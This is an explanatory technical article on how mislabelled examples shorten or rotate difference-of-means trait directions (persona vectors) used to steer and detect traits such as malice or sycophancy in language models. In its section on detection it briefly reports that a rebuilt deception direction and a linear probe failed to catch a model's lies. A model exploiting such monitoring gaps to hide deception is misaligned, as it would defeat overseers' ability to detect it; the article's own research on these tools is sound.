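# How mislabelled examples affect difference-of-means trait directions

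## How a trait direction is computed and where its labels go wrong

A trait direction is a vector that represents a behavioural trait, such as sycophancy or malice, inside a language model. Researchers compute it from two sets of texts, one labelled as showing the trait and the other labelled as lacking it. They record the model's internal state on every text, average within each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is also called a mean-difference vector or, for traits of character, a persona vector. Researchers use it mainly to push a model towards or away from a trait and to detect the trait in what a model writes. The labels come from prompts, automatic judges and human raters. All three sometimes produce wrong labels, so some texts end up in the wrong average. The harm depends on how many texts are mislabelled and whether the errors follow a pattern.

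### Subtracting the means

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents the token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, this vector has 3,584 entries. An answer contains many tokens, so Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, averaged the activations at layer 20 over all the tokens of an answer to get one vector per answer. Most work on traits does something similar at a layer near the middle of the model.

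The texts are contrastive examples: positive ones carry the label "shows the trait", negative ones the label "lacks it". Often they come in matched pairs, two answers to the same question. Whatever the question contributes to the activations is then roughly equal on both sides and drops out in the subtraction. With μ₊ for the mean activation of the positive class and μ₋ for that of the negative class, the trait direction is

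Δ = μ₊ − μ₋

Δ here means the value that unlimited, correctly labelled examples would give. Any value computed from a real dataset is an estimate of Δ.

Suppose three positive examples have the activations (2, 3), (7, 6) and (6, 9), and three negative examples have (0, 1), (1, 0) and (5, 5). The positive examples have mean (5, 6) and the negative ones (2, 2). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the trait direction (3, 4), which has length 5.

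A wrong label can change the length of this vector, its angle, or both. Attenuation shortens the vector without changing its direction, so (1.5, 2) is an attenuated copy of (3, 4). Rotation changes the direction and is usually measured by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, such as (3, 4) and (1.5, 2), 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, which is an angle of about 16 degrees. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so even a cosine of 0.3 is far from what chance would typically produce.

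### Steering and detection

Steering means adding a multiple of the trait direction to the model's activations while it writes:

x → x + αΔ

In the example, α = 1 moves the negative mean (2, 2) to the positive mean (5, 6), and α = −1 moves the positive mean back. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two values as the typical settings for inducing and removing a behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses a different convention that discards the vector's original length. The vector is scaled to length 1, then multiplied by a fixed fraction of the typical activation length at that layer, 0.3 or 0.5 for the base model OLMo-3-7B. If label errors only shorten the vector, they weaken steering under the first convention but have no effect under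 the second.

A trait direction can also be used to detect the trait, by giving each activation a score. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, divide the mean difference by its length to get a unit vector, then score an activation by its projection, which is its dot product with that vector. In this example, the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8). The three positive examples score 3.6, 9.0 and 10.8, and the three negative ones score 0.8, 0.6 and 7.0. A detector also needs a threshold, and one set at 5.3, halfway between the two groups' mean scores, correctly flags two of the three positives and wrongly flags one negative.

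The AUC, also written AUROC, measures the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The six examples form nine such pairs, and only one is in the wrong order (3.6 against 7.0), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the negative examples tend to score above the positive ones. In *The Geometry of Lies*, for example, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published deception direction for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and got an AUC of 0.148 on a set of answers in which the model either lied or told the truth about what it knew.

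A good AUC does not guarantee a useful detector. Al Zami and colleagues set a threshold that flags 1% of the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A linear probe at the middle layer (a linear classifier trained on activations, for example by logistic regression) did well at ranking lies above honest answers, but at that threshold it flagged none of the lies in the same set of answers.

### The persona-vector pipeline

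*Persona vectors* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) introduced an automated method for computing trait directions that much later work copies or adapts. The pipeline takes a trait's name and a plain-language description, and generates pairs of opposing system prompts, which are standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its opposite. The pipeline also needs questions that give the trait a chance to show. A stock example for "evil" asks what to do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside.

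The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. Following the protocol of Chen and colleagues, Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined each of 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction, for 100 prompts per persona. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used five prompt pairs and 40 questions, for 400 answers per trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the same prompt generator to produce five prompt pairs for each of 240 traits.

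Next a second language model, called the judge, scores each answer from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present). Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and checked it against human ratings, according to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026). Researchers use these scores to decide which answers to keep. Karny and colleagues kept answers to trait-seeking prompts that scored above 50 and answers to trait-avoiding prompts that scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of how steering affects the writing and scoring of short answers, took its filtering rule from Chen and colleagues. It required answers to score at least 50 for both the trait and coherence, so that garbled text would not enter the average. Geng and colleagues were stricter and dropped all answers that scored between 30 and 70.

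The pipeline averages the activations over the tokens of each kept answer, then over the answers on each side, and subtracts one side's average from the other's. It can do this at every layer, and the researcher picks one layer to work with.

In this pipeline, each answer is labelled according to the prompt that produced it. The judge can discard an answer but never relabels it. A wrong label therefore gets into the dataset only when the model doesn't do what the prompt asked and the judge fails to discard the answer. Without a filter, every answer that doesn't follow its prompt is mislabelled. If a judge or a person labels the answers directly, labels are wrong only when the labeller misjudges an answer.

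### Where wrong labels come from

Models often fail to follow their system prompts, most often when the trait is nasty. Zeng and colleagues could not build an "evil" vector for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in the standard way because the model refused every request to act evil, which left the positive group empty. Geng and colleagues tried to get at least ten strong answers for each end of 402 trait scales. On 54 of these scales, one end was morally worse than the other. When the prompt only named the trait, the worse end fell short of ten strong answers on 18 of the 54. It reached ten on all 54 when the prompt asked the model to play a fictional character known for the trait.

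Milder failures are common too. Al Zami and colleagues asked for honest and deceptive role-play, and their judge rated 3,599 of 5,250 answers (69%) as fully in role. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) accepted a pair only if both answers fitted their prompts. For "evil", the first round did not always yield enough pairs, so they had to adapt the prompts and add variants of the instruction. All these failures occur before filtering. If a builder skips the filter, they stay in the data as label errors, or at least as labels that overstate what the text shows, since an answer can miss the top score and still partly fit its label.

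Judges err too, and their measured error rate depends heavily on which examples the researchers check. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that people agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 91% of the time, but they used pairs in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. Such pairs are easier to judge than answers near the study's cut-off of 50, which are the most likely to be mislabelled. Geng and colleagues included middling answers in their sample of 100, and agreement with the same judge was 73%. In *The Company You Keep* (2026), the judge classified models' replies to manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic users and matched the majority of three human annotators on 82.7% of 52 samples. That figure slightly overstates agreement, because the 52 exclude three samples on which all three annotators chose different labels.

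Human raters are the usual standard for judges, but they disagree with each other nearly as much as judges disagree with them. In Geng and colleagues' study, pairwise agreement among the four raters was 76%. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests whether models' responses break rules against harmful conduct, two people agreed 88.9% of the time, and a person and the judge agreed 86.7% of the time. When two raters give different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so 24% disagreement implies an average error rate of at least 12% per rater, and 11.1% implies at least 5.6%. This assumes that every text has a right answer, which may not be true for a trait like "charismatic". The judge's errors therefore don't account for all of the 27% disagreement between judge and raters.

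The last source of wrong labels is clerical error. Many steering datasets consist of triples: a prompt, an answer without the behaviour, and an answer with it. If the two answers are in the wrong order, each goes into the other's average. Anderson and colleagues define mislabelling as this swap and call it common, but they introduced the swaps in their study themselves, in chosen proportions. There seems to be no published count of accidental swaps in the datasets people use. A typical rate would not mean much anyway, because a bug of this kind might affect no pairs or every pair from one source file.

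### Flip rate and contamination rate

Two numbers are called the "error rate", and confusing them can make an estimate of the damage wrong by a large factor. One is the flip rate, the chance that an example of a given true class gets the wrong label. It is written ρ₊ for truly positive examples, ρ₋ for truly negative ones, and ρ when the two rates are equal. A judge has one flip rate for each class, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them by running the judge on a calibration set labelled by people.

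The contamination rate is the share of a labelled group that truly belongs to the other class: a in the positive group, b in the negative group. The flip rate divides the misfiled examples by the size of the class they came from, and the contamination rate divides the same examples by the size of the group they landed in. If a share π of all examples is truly positive, then

a = (1 − π)ρ₋ / [(1 − π)ρ₋ + π(1 − ρ₊)]

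b = πρ₊ / [πρ₊ + (1 − π)(1 − ρ₋)]

With equal classes and a shared flip rate, both expressions reduce to ρ, so the distinction is easy to miss. The same holds for swapped pairs. If 10% of the pairs are in the wrong order, then ρ, a and b are all 10%. With unequal classes, the three values can differ widely. For example, with 900 true positives, 100 true negatives and a flip rate of 10%, the negative group receives 90 true negatives and 90 mislabelled positives, so half of it is wrong, while only 10 of the 820 examples in the positive group are wrong.

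Real judge data show the same gap. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, the judge and human raters both called an answer correct in 61.2% of cases and both called it incorrect in 27.1%. The judge alone rejected 10.8%, and the human raters alone rejected 0.9%. If the human ratings are taken as the truth, the judge flipped 15% of the correct answers (10.8 out of 72.0) and 3% of the incorrect ones (0.9 out of 28.0). The judge labelled 37.9% of all answers incorrect, including the 10.8% that were correct, so the contamination rate of the "incorrect" group is 28%. The rate for the "correct" group is 1.4%. Neither contamination rate can be calculated from the overall agreement of 88.3% alone.

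A mean depends on every example that goes into it, so mislabelled examples affect the trait direction. For persona vectors, the closest thing to a direct measurement of contamination comes from Geng and colleagues. Of the answers that passed their filter, human raters saw the intended trait in 79%, could not tell in 15%, and saw the opposite trait in 6%. The contamination rate is 6% under the strict definition, which counts only answers showing the opposite trait, and 21% if the unclear answers are included. The sample was small, and the 6% amounts to about four answers.

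Their figures can also be used to work out how the pipeline's two failures combine. The filter kept 82% of the answers in which people saw the intended trait and 37% of those in which they did not. If the model follows its prompt 95% of the time, answers without the trait make up about 2% of what the filter keeps (0.05 × 0.37 / (0.05 × 0.37 + 0.95 × 0.82)). If the model follows its prompt only half the time, they make up 31%. The same judge can therefore leave few mislabelled answers for a trait the model reliably shows when prompted, such as politeness, but many for one it often fails to show, such as malice.

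### Symmetric, class-dependent and example-dependent noise

The effect of label noise, or wrong labels, on a vector depends on the noise's pattern as well as its rate. Symmetric noise flips labels at the same rate in both classes, regardless of the text's content. A script that swaps each stored pair with a probability of 5% would produce symmetric noise, as did the random swaps in Anderson and colleagues' experiment.

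Class-dependent noise, also called asymmetric noise, has a different flip rate in each class, but within a class the chance of a flip doesn't depend on the text. In *UDHRBench* (2026), where judges looked for human-rights violations in models' responses, a judge named Fanar missed violations far more often than it flagged acceptable responses, by about fourteen to one under one prompt and twenty to one under another. These are ratios of counts, so the ratio of flip rates depends on how many responses contained violations. Other judges make the opposite error more often, giving the positive label to negatives. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this agreeableness bias: judges reliably accept good outputs but often fail to reject bad ones. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that such judges reject fewer than 25% of bad outputs, which means a flip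 rate above 75% in that class. If such a judge sorted texts by trait, it would put many negatives in the positive group and leave the negative group much cleaner.

With example-dependent noise, the chance of a labelling error varies with the content of the text. Answer length is the standard example. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) padded answers with a fixed string of harmless filler and measured a bias that ranged from 0.547 for the weakest judge to about 0.13 for the strongest ones. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve such biases, including length and appeals to authority, and found that strong judges remained susceptible to several of them. Refusals probably cause errors of this kind too, since a model told to be evil is more likely to refuse a question about poisoning someone than one about a lost wallet. The mislabelled examples therefore share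 something besides the wrong label, such as their length or a topic like poison.

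## Mislabelling at a fixed rate shortens the vector without turning it

Under symmetric and class-dependent noise, every example in a class is equally likely to be mislabelled, so the mislabelled examples in each class are a random sample of that class. These errors shorten the trait vector without changing its direction, even when one class has far more of them than the other.

### The derivation

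A share 1 − a of the labelled positive group is truly positive and has mean activation μ₊. The remaining share a is truly negative and has mean μ₋. The group's mean is the weighted average of the two, and the same goes for the labelled negative group:

noisy positive mean = (1 − a)μ₊ + aμ₋

noisy negative mean = (1 − b)μ₋ + bμ₊

Subtracting the negative mean from the positive one gives μ₊ the coefficient 1 − a − b and μ₋ the coefficient −(1 − a − b), so

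noisy trait direction = (1 − a − b)(μ₊ − μ₋) = (1 − a − b)Δ

In the example from the previous section, the class means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and Δ is (3, 4). Contamination of 20% in both groups moves the positive mean to (4.4, 5.2) and the negative mean to (2.6, 2.8). Their difference is (1.8, 2.4), which is 0.6 times (3, 4). If all the errors are in the positive group instead, with a = 40% and b = 0, the positive mean moves to (3.8, 4.4), the negative mean stays at (2, 2), and the difference is again (1.8, 2.4).

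The vector keeps its direction even when the errors are lopsided. Random negatives in the positive group pull its mean straight towards μ₋, and random positives in the negative group pull that mean straight towards μ₊. Both noisy means therefore stay on the line through μ₊ and μ₋, and so does the vector between them. Lopsided errors do move the midpoint between the means, here from (3.5, 4) to (2.9, 3.2), which matters for a detector's threshold.

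With balanced classes and symmetric noise, a and b both equal ρ, so the result is (1 − 2ρ)Δ. The vector keeps 0.9 of its length at 5% errors, 0.6 at 20%, 0.2 at 40% and none at 50%. Above 50% it points backwards, so adding it to the activations would weaken the trait. The vector points the right way as long as a + b is below 1, even if one of the rates is above one half. For example, if 70% of the positive group is actually negative and 10% of the negative group is actually positive, the direction is still right, but the vector keeps only 0.2 of its length.

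### Mutual contamination models

Statisticians call this set-up a mutual contamination model, in which each observed group is a mixture of the two true classes. Later papers credit the framework to *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013). Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, interpret its two parameters as contamination rates. The main alternative is the label-flipping model, which starts from flip rates. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (2017) compares the two and uses the contamination model because it is easier to study there whether the data determine the error rates. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, showed that class-dependent flipping is a special case of mutual contamination, so a result proved for contamination rates also applies to flip rates.

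The closest published form of the result is in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019), which studies how to limit the gap between a classifier's average loss on two groups of people, such as men and women, when some records list the wrong group. The paper proves that contamination multiplies the gap by 1 − a − b. If the rates are 10% and 20%, a true gap of 0.10 becomes 0.07 in the records, so keeping the true gap within 0.10 requires limiting the recorded gap to 0.07. The proof uses the more general fact that, for any numerical function of an example, contamination multiplies the difference between the two groups' averages by 1 − a − b. Each entry of the activation vector is such a function, so all 3,584 entries of the trait direction shrink by the same factor, and the vector gets shorter without changing direction.

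Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, write the factor as the share of true positives in the positive group minus their share in the negative group. This form is easier to interpret because it shows that the vector's length depends on how much the two groups differ in composition. With 20% contamination on both sides, the factor is 80% minus 20%, or 0.6.

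This reading also covers the case with no negative labels. Suppose a researcher compares texts that reliably show a trait with a random pool of ordinary text. The pool contains the trait at its natural rate π, so a = 0 and b = π, as Menon and colleagues work out for learning from positive and unlabelled data. The vector is then (1 − π)Δ. If 5% of ordinary texts show the trait, using the pool instead of labelled negatives makes the vector 5% shorter. This holds only if the pool resembles the clean negatives in everything except the trait. That is a strong condition if the positives come from role-play prompts and the pool comes from web pages.

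Epidemiologists call a similar effect bias towards the null. They call misclassification of exposure non-differential when its rate is the same for people with and without the disease. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence*, such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is, which is a particular worry in studies that find almost no association. A trait label corresponds to the exposure and the activation to the outcome. A short trait direction may therefore mean that activations at that layer differ little with the trait, or that they differ a lot but the labels are poor. Noisy data alone generally can't distinguish the two because, as Menon and colleagues point out, contaminated groups don't determine the contamination rates without further assumptions about the classes.

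### What the result assumes

The main assumption is that the mislabelling rate is fixed within each class. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) treats such class-dependent noise as a special case of a broader model in which noise can also depend on the example. The derivation also works under a slightly weaker condition, that the mislabelled members of each class have the same mean activation as the whole class. This is true whenever the chance of a flip is uncorrelated with every entry of the activation within the class. Few real biases are likely to meet this condition, because a model's activations reflect length, topic, tone and much else about a text.

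The derivation also assumes that every text truly belongs to one class or the other, but garbled text and refusals may belong to neither. Suppose junk with mean activation μⱼ replaces a share c of the examples in each group. Then cμⱼ appears in both means and cancels in the subtraction, leaving (1 − c)Δ. This again shortens the vector without turning it, but by less than swapped labels do. With 40% junk the vector keeps 0.6 of its length, compared with 0.2 when 40% of the labels are swapped. Junk in only one group does not cancel. If a model refuses a share a of the requests to act evil and the refusals stay in the positive group, the result is Δ + a(μᵣ − μ₊), where μᵣ is the mean activation of the refusals. That vector is not parallel to Δ unless μᵣ lies on the line through the two class means.

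Anderson and colleagues used 800 training pairs per behaviour and corrupted up to 40% of them, either by swapping the two answers or by replacing the text with junk (random characters of matching length). For a behaviour called survival instinct, neither kind of corruption changed the vector's cosine with the clean vector much. Both shortened the vector along the clean direction, and swaps shortened it much more than junk did. The two formulas predict this pattern. The experiment tests only random errors, because the researchers chose the corrupted pairs themselves.

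The same reasoning gives a rough figure for the pipeline of Geng and colleagues, whose raters saw the intended trait in 79% of the filtered answers and the opposite trait in 6%. If these shares hold on both sides, the errors are random within each class, and the remaining, unclear answers have the same mean activation on both sides, then the unclear answers cancel and the vector keeps 0.79 − 0.06 = 0.73 of its length. If every unclear answer belonged to the opposite class, the vector would keep 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58.

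Finally, the result describes unlimited data. In a finite dataset it holds on average over all the ways the errors could have fallen. The six examples in the previous section form three pairs. Swapping one pair out of three should multiply (3, 4) by 1 − 2/3, giving (1, 1.33). The actual result depends on which pair it is:

| Pair in the wrong order | Resulting vector |
|---|---|
| (2, 3) and (0, 1) | (1.67, 2.67) |
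| (7, 6) and (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (6, 9) and (5, 5) | (2.33, 1.33) |
| Average of the three | (1, 1.33) |

The average matches the formula exactly, but none of the three vectors does, and one of them points away from the trait. With thousands of examples, different random draws give much more similar results.

The derivation assumes nothing else about the activations. They need not be normally distributed, the two classes may overlap, and the groups may differ in size.

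### Converting flip rates, and the problem of rare traits

Judges are usually described by flip rates, while the length of the vector depends on contamination rates. Inserting the conversion formulas from the previous section into 1 − a − b gives

length kept = π(1 − π)(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) / [q(1 − q)]

where π is the share of texts that truly show the trait and q is the share labelled as showing it, q = π(1 − ρ₊) + (1 − π)ρ₋.

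Suppose a judge labels 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, missing 30% of the positives and wrongly flagging 5% of the negatives. The positive group receives 700 true positives and 50 negatives, so a is 6.7%. The negative group receives 950 true negatives and 300 positives, so b is 24%. The vector keeps 0.69 of its length. If the same 350 errors were split evenly between the classes, it would keep 0.65. When the true classes are balanced, a given number of errors shortens the vector most if the flip rates are equal, because q(1 − q) is largest when the judge assigns both labels equally often.

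Now suppose only 100 of 2,000 texts show the trait, as might happen if a researcher ran a judge over ordinary chat logs. The judge finds all 100 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,900, which is 95 texts. More than 95% of its labels are correct, but 95 of the 195 texts in the positive group don't show the trait, so the vector keeps only 0.51 of its length.

| Texts with the trait | Positives missed (ρ₊) | Negatives flagged (ρ₋) | a | b | Length kept |
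|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 30% | 5% | 6.7% | 24% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0% | 75% | 43% | 0% | 0.57 |
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 49% | 0% | 0.51 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0% | 5% | 83% | 0% | 0.17 |

For a rare trait, false positives cause nearly all the shortening. When the trait occurs in 5% of texts, a judge that misses 30% of the positives but never flags a negative shortens the vector by 2%. At that frequency, a judge with no misses can wrongly flag at most about 0.6% of the negatives if the vector is to keep 0.9 of its length. The shortcut 1 − 2ρ needs balanced classes. In the row with 5% errors in both classes, it would give 0.90, but the true figure is 0.50.

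The row with 75% false positives resembles the agreeable judges described in the previous section. If the classes are balanced and such a judge accepts every good output, the vector keeps more than half its length. Its direction also stays the same if the bad outputs the judge accepts are typical of bad outputs in general. That is doubtful, since a lenient judge presumably accepts the ones that look most like good answers.

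### Averaging label times activation does turn the vector

The result holds only if each group's sum is divided by that group's own size. A popular shortcut skips this step. It codes the labels as +1 and −1, multiplies each activation by its label, and averages over the whole dataset. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016) call this average the mean operator in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*. They study it because several common losses, including the logistic loss, depend on the labels only through this vector when the classifier is linear. For the unhinged loss, which is linear, the mean operator directly sets the direction of the trained classifier.

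With clean labels and equal classes, the mean operator is exactly Δ/2, so it has the right direction. Call its clean value M, and let m be the mean activation of all the texts together. Flipping positives at rate ρ₊ and negatives at rate ρ₋ changes it to

(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)M + (ρ₋ − ρ₊)m

The first term shortens the vector. The second adds a multiple of the overall mean m, which has no particular relation to the trait. This second term vanishes only if the flip rates are equal or m is zero, so unequal flip rates turn this vector, as one might expect.

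The turn can be large. In the running example with equal classes, M is (1.5, 2) and m is (3.5, 4). If labelling misses 30% of the positives and flags 5% of the negatives, the noisy mean operator is 0.65M − 0.25m = (0.1, 0.3), which is 18 degrees away from Δ = (3, 4). The angle is this small only because m points in almost the same direction as Δ. If something shared by all the texts added 20 to the first entry of every activation, M and Δ would not change, but m would become (23.5, 4) and the noisy mean operator (−4.9, 0.3). That is about 123 degrees away from Δ, so steering with it would push against the trait. The difference between the two labelled groups' means is 0.69 times (3, 4), with or without the extra 20.

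Subtracting group means gives each of the n₊ labelled positives a weight of 1/n₊ and each of the n₋ labelled negatives a weight of −1/n₋. These weights add up to zero, so anything all the texts share cancels. The mean operator instead gives each example a weight of 1/n or −1/n, where n is the total number of examples, so the weights add up to zero only if both labels occur equally often. A judge with unequal flip rates upsets that balance, and so do unequal classes, even when every label is correct.

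Ordinary code can compute a trait direction this way by accident. It might add the activations of positives, subtract those of negatives, and divide by the total number of texts. The result looks right on balanced data but goes wrong once a judge relabels some answers and leaves the groups unequal in size. Similarly, if a filter drops answers from only one side of a set of matched pairs and the code still divides both sums by the original number of pairs, the weights no longer cancel. A single gradient step of logistic regression, starting from zero weights and without an intercept, also produces a multiple of the mean operator. Swapping the labels within pairs doesn't cause this problem, because each swap moves one example each way and the two groups stay the same size.

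If the flip rates are known, Patrini and colleagues recover the mean operator M on average by subtracting ρ₋ − ρ₊ from every noisy label before averaging, then dividing the result by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. (The last formula for the estimator in their appendix mistakenly has a plus sign between the two rates; the version in the main text is correct.) A second method works without the flip rates. They show that the mean operator equals the covariance between activation and label plus a multiple of the overall mean. Subtracting the overall mean from every activation first removes the second term, leaving a vector that points along Δ.

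To find the error in existing code, one can add the same large constant vector to every activation and recompute the trait direction. A correct difference of means stays the same, apart from rounding.

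## Small samples in many dimensions: how random mislabelling turns the estimate

When labels are wrong at a fixed rate, the vectors from many datasets average to a shortened copy of Δ. The vector from a single dataset also contains sampling error, which points in a random direction. Over hundreds or thousands of dimensions, this error can add up to the length of Δ. Mislabelling shrinks the part of the vector that carries the trait but leaves the sampling error almost as large, so the vector turns further away from Δ.

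### The cosine formula

Take n examples, half labelled positive and half negative. The covariance matrix Σ describes how activations vary among examples of the same class, and its trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances in all dimensions. Suppose both classes share Σ. The mean of n/2 examples has a total variance of 2tr(Σ)/n, and the difference between two such means has twice that:

expected squared length of the error = 4tr(Σ)/n

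In many dimensions, nearly all of this error is perpendicular to Δ. The estimate is then the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle whose other two sides are Δ and the error. Dividing the length of Δ, written ‖Δ‖, by the hypotenuse gives the cosine between the estimate and Δ:

cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + r), where r = 4tr(Σ)/(n‖Δ‖²)

Now flip each label with probability ρ. The first side of the triangle shrinks to (1 − 2ρ)‖Δ‖. Each labelled group now mixes two classes, so its members vary more than those of a pure class, but the extra variation runs from one class mean to the other. It adds ρ(1 − ρ)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ and nothing in any other direction. That makes the vector's length less predictable without making the perpendicular error any longer. The cosine becomes

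cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + r/(1 − 2ρ)²)

Suppose the activations have 225 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each, and ‖Δ‖ = 3. Then tr(Σ) is 225 and r is 100/n. With 1,000 examples, the sampling error in each entry of the vector has a standard deviation of 0.06, but across all 225 entries the error has a length of about 0.95. With no mislabelling, the signal has length 3 and the cosine is 0.95. With 20% of examples mislabelled, the signal shrinks to 1.8 and the cosine to 0.88. With 30% mislabelled, the signal is 1.2 and the cosine 0.78. With 40% mislabelled, the signal is 0.6, shorter than the sampling error, and the cosine is 0.53, an angle of 58 degrees. These are typical values, and individual datasets vary around them. With 40% mislabelled, about two thirds of datasets would give a cosine between roughly 0.46 and 0.6.

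Dividing the vector by 1 − 2ρ restores the length of the signal but lengthens the error by the same factor, so rescaling doesn't correct the vector's direction.

### Effective sample size

The formula depends on n and ρ only through n(1 − 2ρ)², the effective sample size. This is the number of correctly labelled examples that would give an equally accurate direction. For 1,000 examples, it is 640 when 10% are mislabelled, 360 at 20%, 160 at 30% and 40 at 40%.

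A wrong label does more harm than a missing one. If 200 of 1,000 examples are mislabelled, deleting them leaves 800 correctly labelled examples, while keeping them leaves the equivalent of 360. Each wrong label cancels a correct one's contribution to the signal, but both examples still add to the sampling error.

To find the error rate that keeps the cosine at a target c, solve the formula for ρ:

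ρ = ½(1 − √(rc²/(1 − c²)))

The table applies this to the example with 225 dimensions and a target of 0.8.

| Examples | Cosine, no errors | 20% errors | 30% errors | 40% errors | Error rate at which the cosine is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 29% |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 35% |
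| 8,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 43% |

With fewer than 178 examples, the estimate falls short of 0.8 even if every label is correct. Above that, the tolerable error rate rises quickly with sample size, then levels off as it approaches 50%, where no signal is left at any sample size. Relatively few extra examples can therefore offset a moderate error rate, but a high one requires many more.

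The number of dimensions matters only through tr(Σ). If the activations had 3,584 dimensions of unit variance and ‖Δ‖ were still 3, every sample size in the table would need to be about 16 times as large. The increase may be smaller in a real model, because Δ can also be longer when the classes have more dimensions in which to differ.

For labelled groups of unequal sizes n₊ and n₋, with contamination rates a and b, the effective sample size is

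4(1 − a − b)²n₊n₋/n

The judge in the previous section found all 100 positives among 2,000 texts but also flagged 95 negatives. Its labels have an effective sample size of 185, which gives a cosine of 0.81 in the 225-dimensional example. Perfect labels would raise these only to 380 and 0.89, because the mean of 100 positives is imprecise even when every label is correct. With 1,000 texts in each class, perfect labels would give a cosine of 0.98.

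### Uneven variance

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The expected squared error still depends only on the total variance, tr(Σ), so r stays the same. Strictly, the total should exclude the variance along Δ, but this matters only if Δ is a high-variance direction. Uneven variance does change the direction of the error and how much the cosine differs between datasets.

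Suppose the total variance in the example is still 225, but a single direction perpendicular to Δ accounts for 125 of it. With 1,000 examples and 30% errors, the formula still gives a cosine of 0.78. If the variance were spread evenly across directions, the cosine would fall between 0.72 and 0.84 in about 19 datasets in 20, because the combined length of 225 small errors is nearly the same in every dataset. In the uneven case, more than half of the expected squared error comes from one random number, the error along the high-variance direction. When that number is close to zero, the cosine is about 0.88, but in roughly one dataset in 20 the cosine is below 0.61.

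The error also stays along the same high-variance line, though its sign can change. This makes a detector worse than you would expect from the cosine, because the activations it scores vary most along that line.

### Matched pairs

With matched pairs, the trait direction is the average of the pair differences, each being the positive answer's activation minus the negative one's. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of that pair's difference and does nothing else. With m pairs, a swap rate of ρ and Σ_d for the covariance of the correctly ordered differences, the cosine is

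cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + q/(m(1 − 2ρ)²)), where q = tr(Σ_d)/‖Δ‖²

The quantity q measures how widely the pair differences scatter around their mean, relative to the length of that mean. If the two answers in a pair were independent, Σ_d would be 2Σ and the formula would match the earlier one.

In practice, the two examples in a pair share a prompt, so the prompt's contribution cancels. If half of the variance within each class comes from the prompt, matching halves r, which has the same effect as doubling the number of examples. In the running example with 1,000 examples and 40% errors, this raises the cosine from 0.53 to 0.67. The prompts still cancel when labels are swapped within a pair, because each prompt still appears once on each side.

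Independent labelling errors on the two answers in a pair undo part of the matching. If a judge labels each answer separately with a flip rate of 20%, both answers in a pair get the same label 32% of the time. Their shared prompt then enters one group twice and the other not at all. Averaged over the dataset, this restores 64% of the prompt variance that matching removed. For a flip rate of ρ, the fraction restored is 4ρ(1 − ρ).

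### The true vector and the clean vector

All the cosines so far compare an estimate with Δ, which nobody can observe. Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose usually compare the corrupted vector with the clean vector from the same examples instead. The two vectors share much of their sampling error, so they agree better with each other than the corrupted one agrees with Δ. The three cosines are related by

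cosine with Δ ≈ cosine with the clean vector × cosine of the clean vector with Δ

In the running example with 200 examples and 20% errors, the corrupted vector has a cosine of 0.79 with the clean vector but only 0.65 with Δ. With no errors, the cosine with the clean vector is 1 by definition, while the cosine with Δ is 0.82. Comparing the corrupted vector with the clean one therefore measures only the error that mislabelling adds and leaves out the error already in the clean vector.

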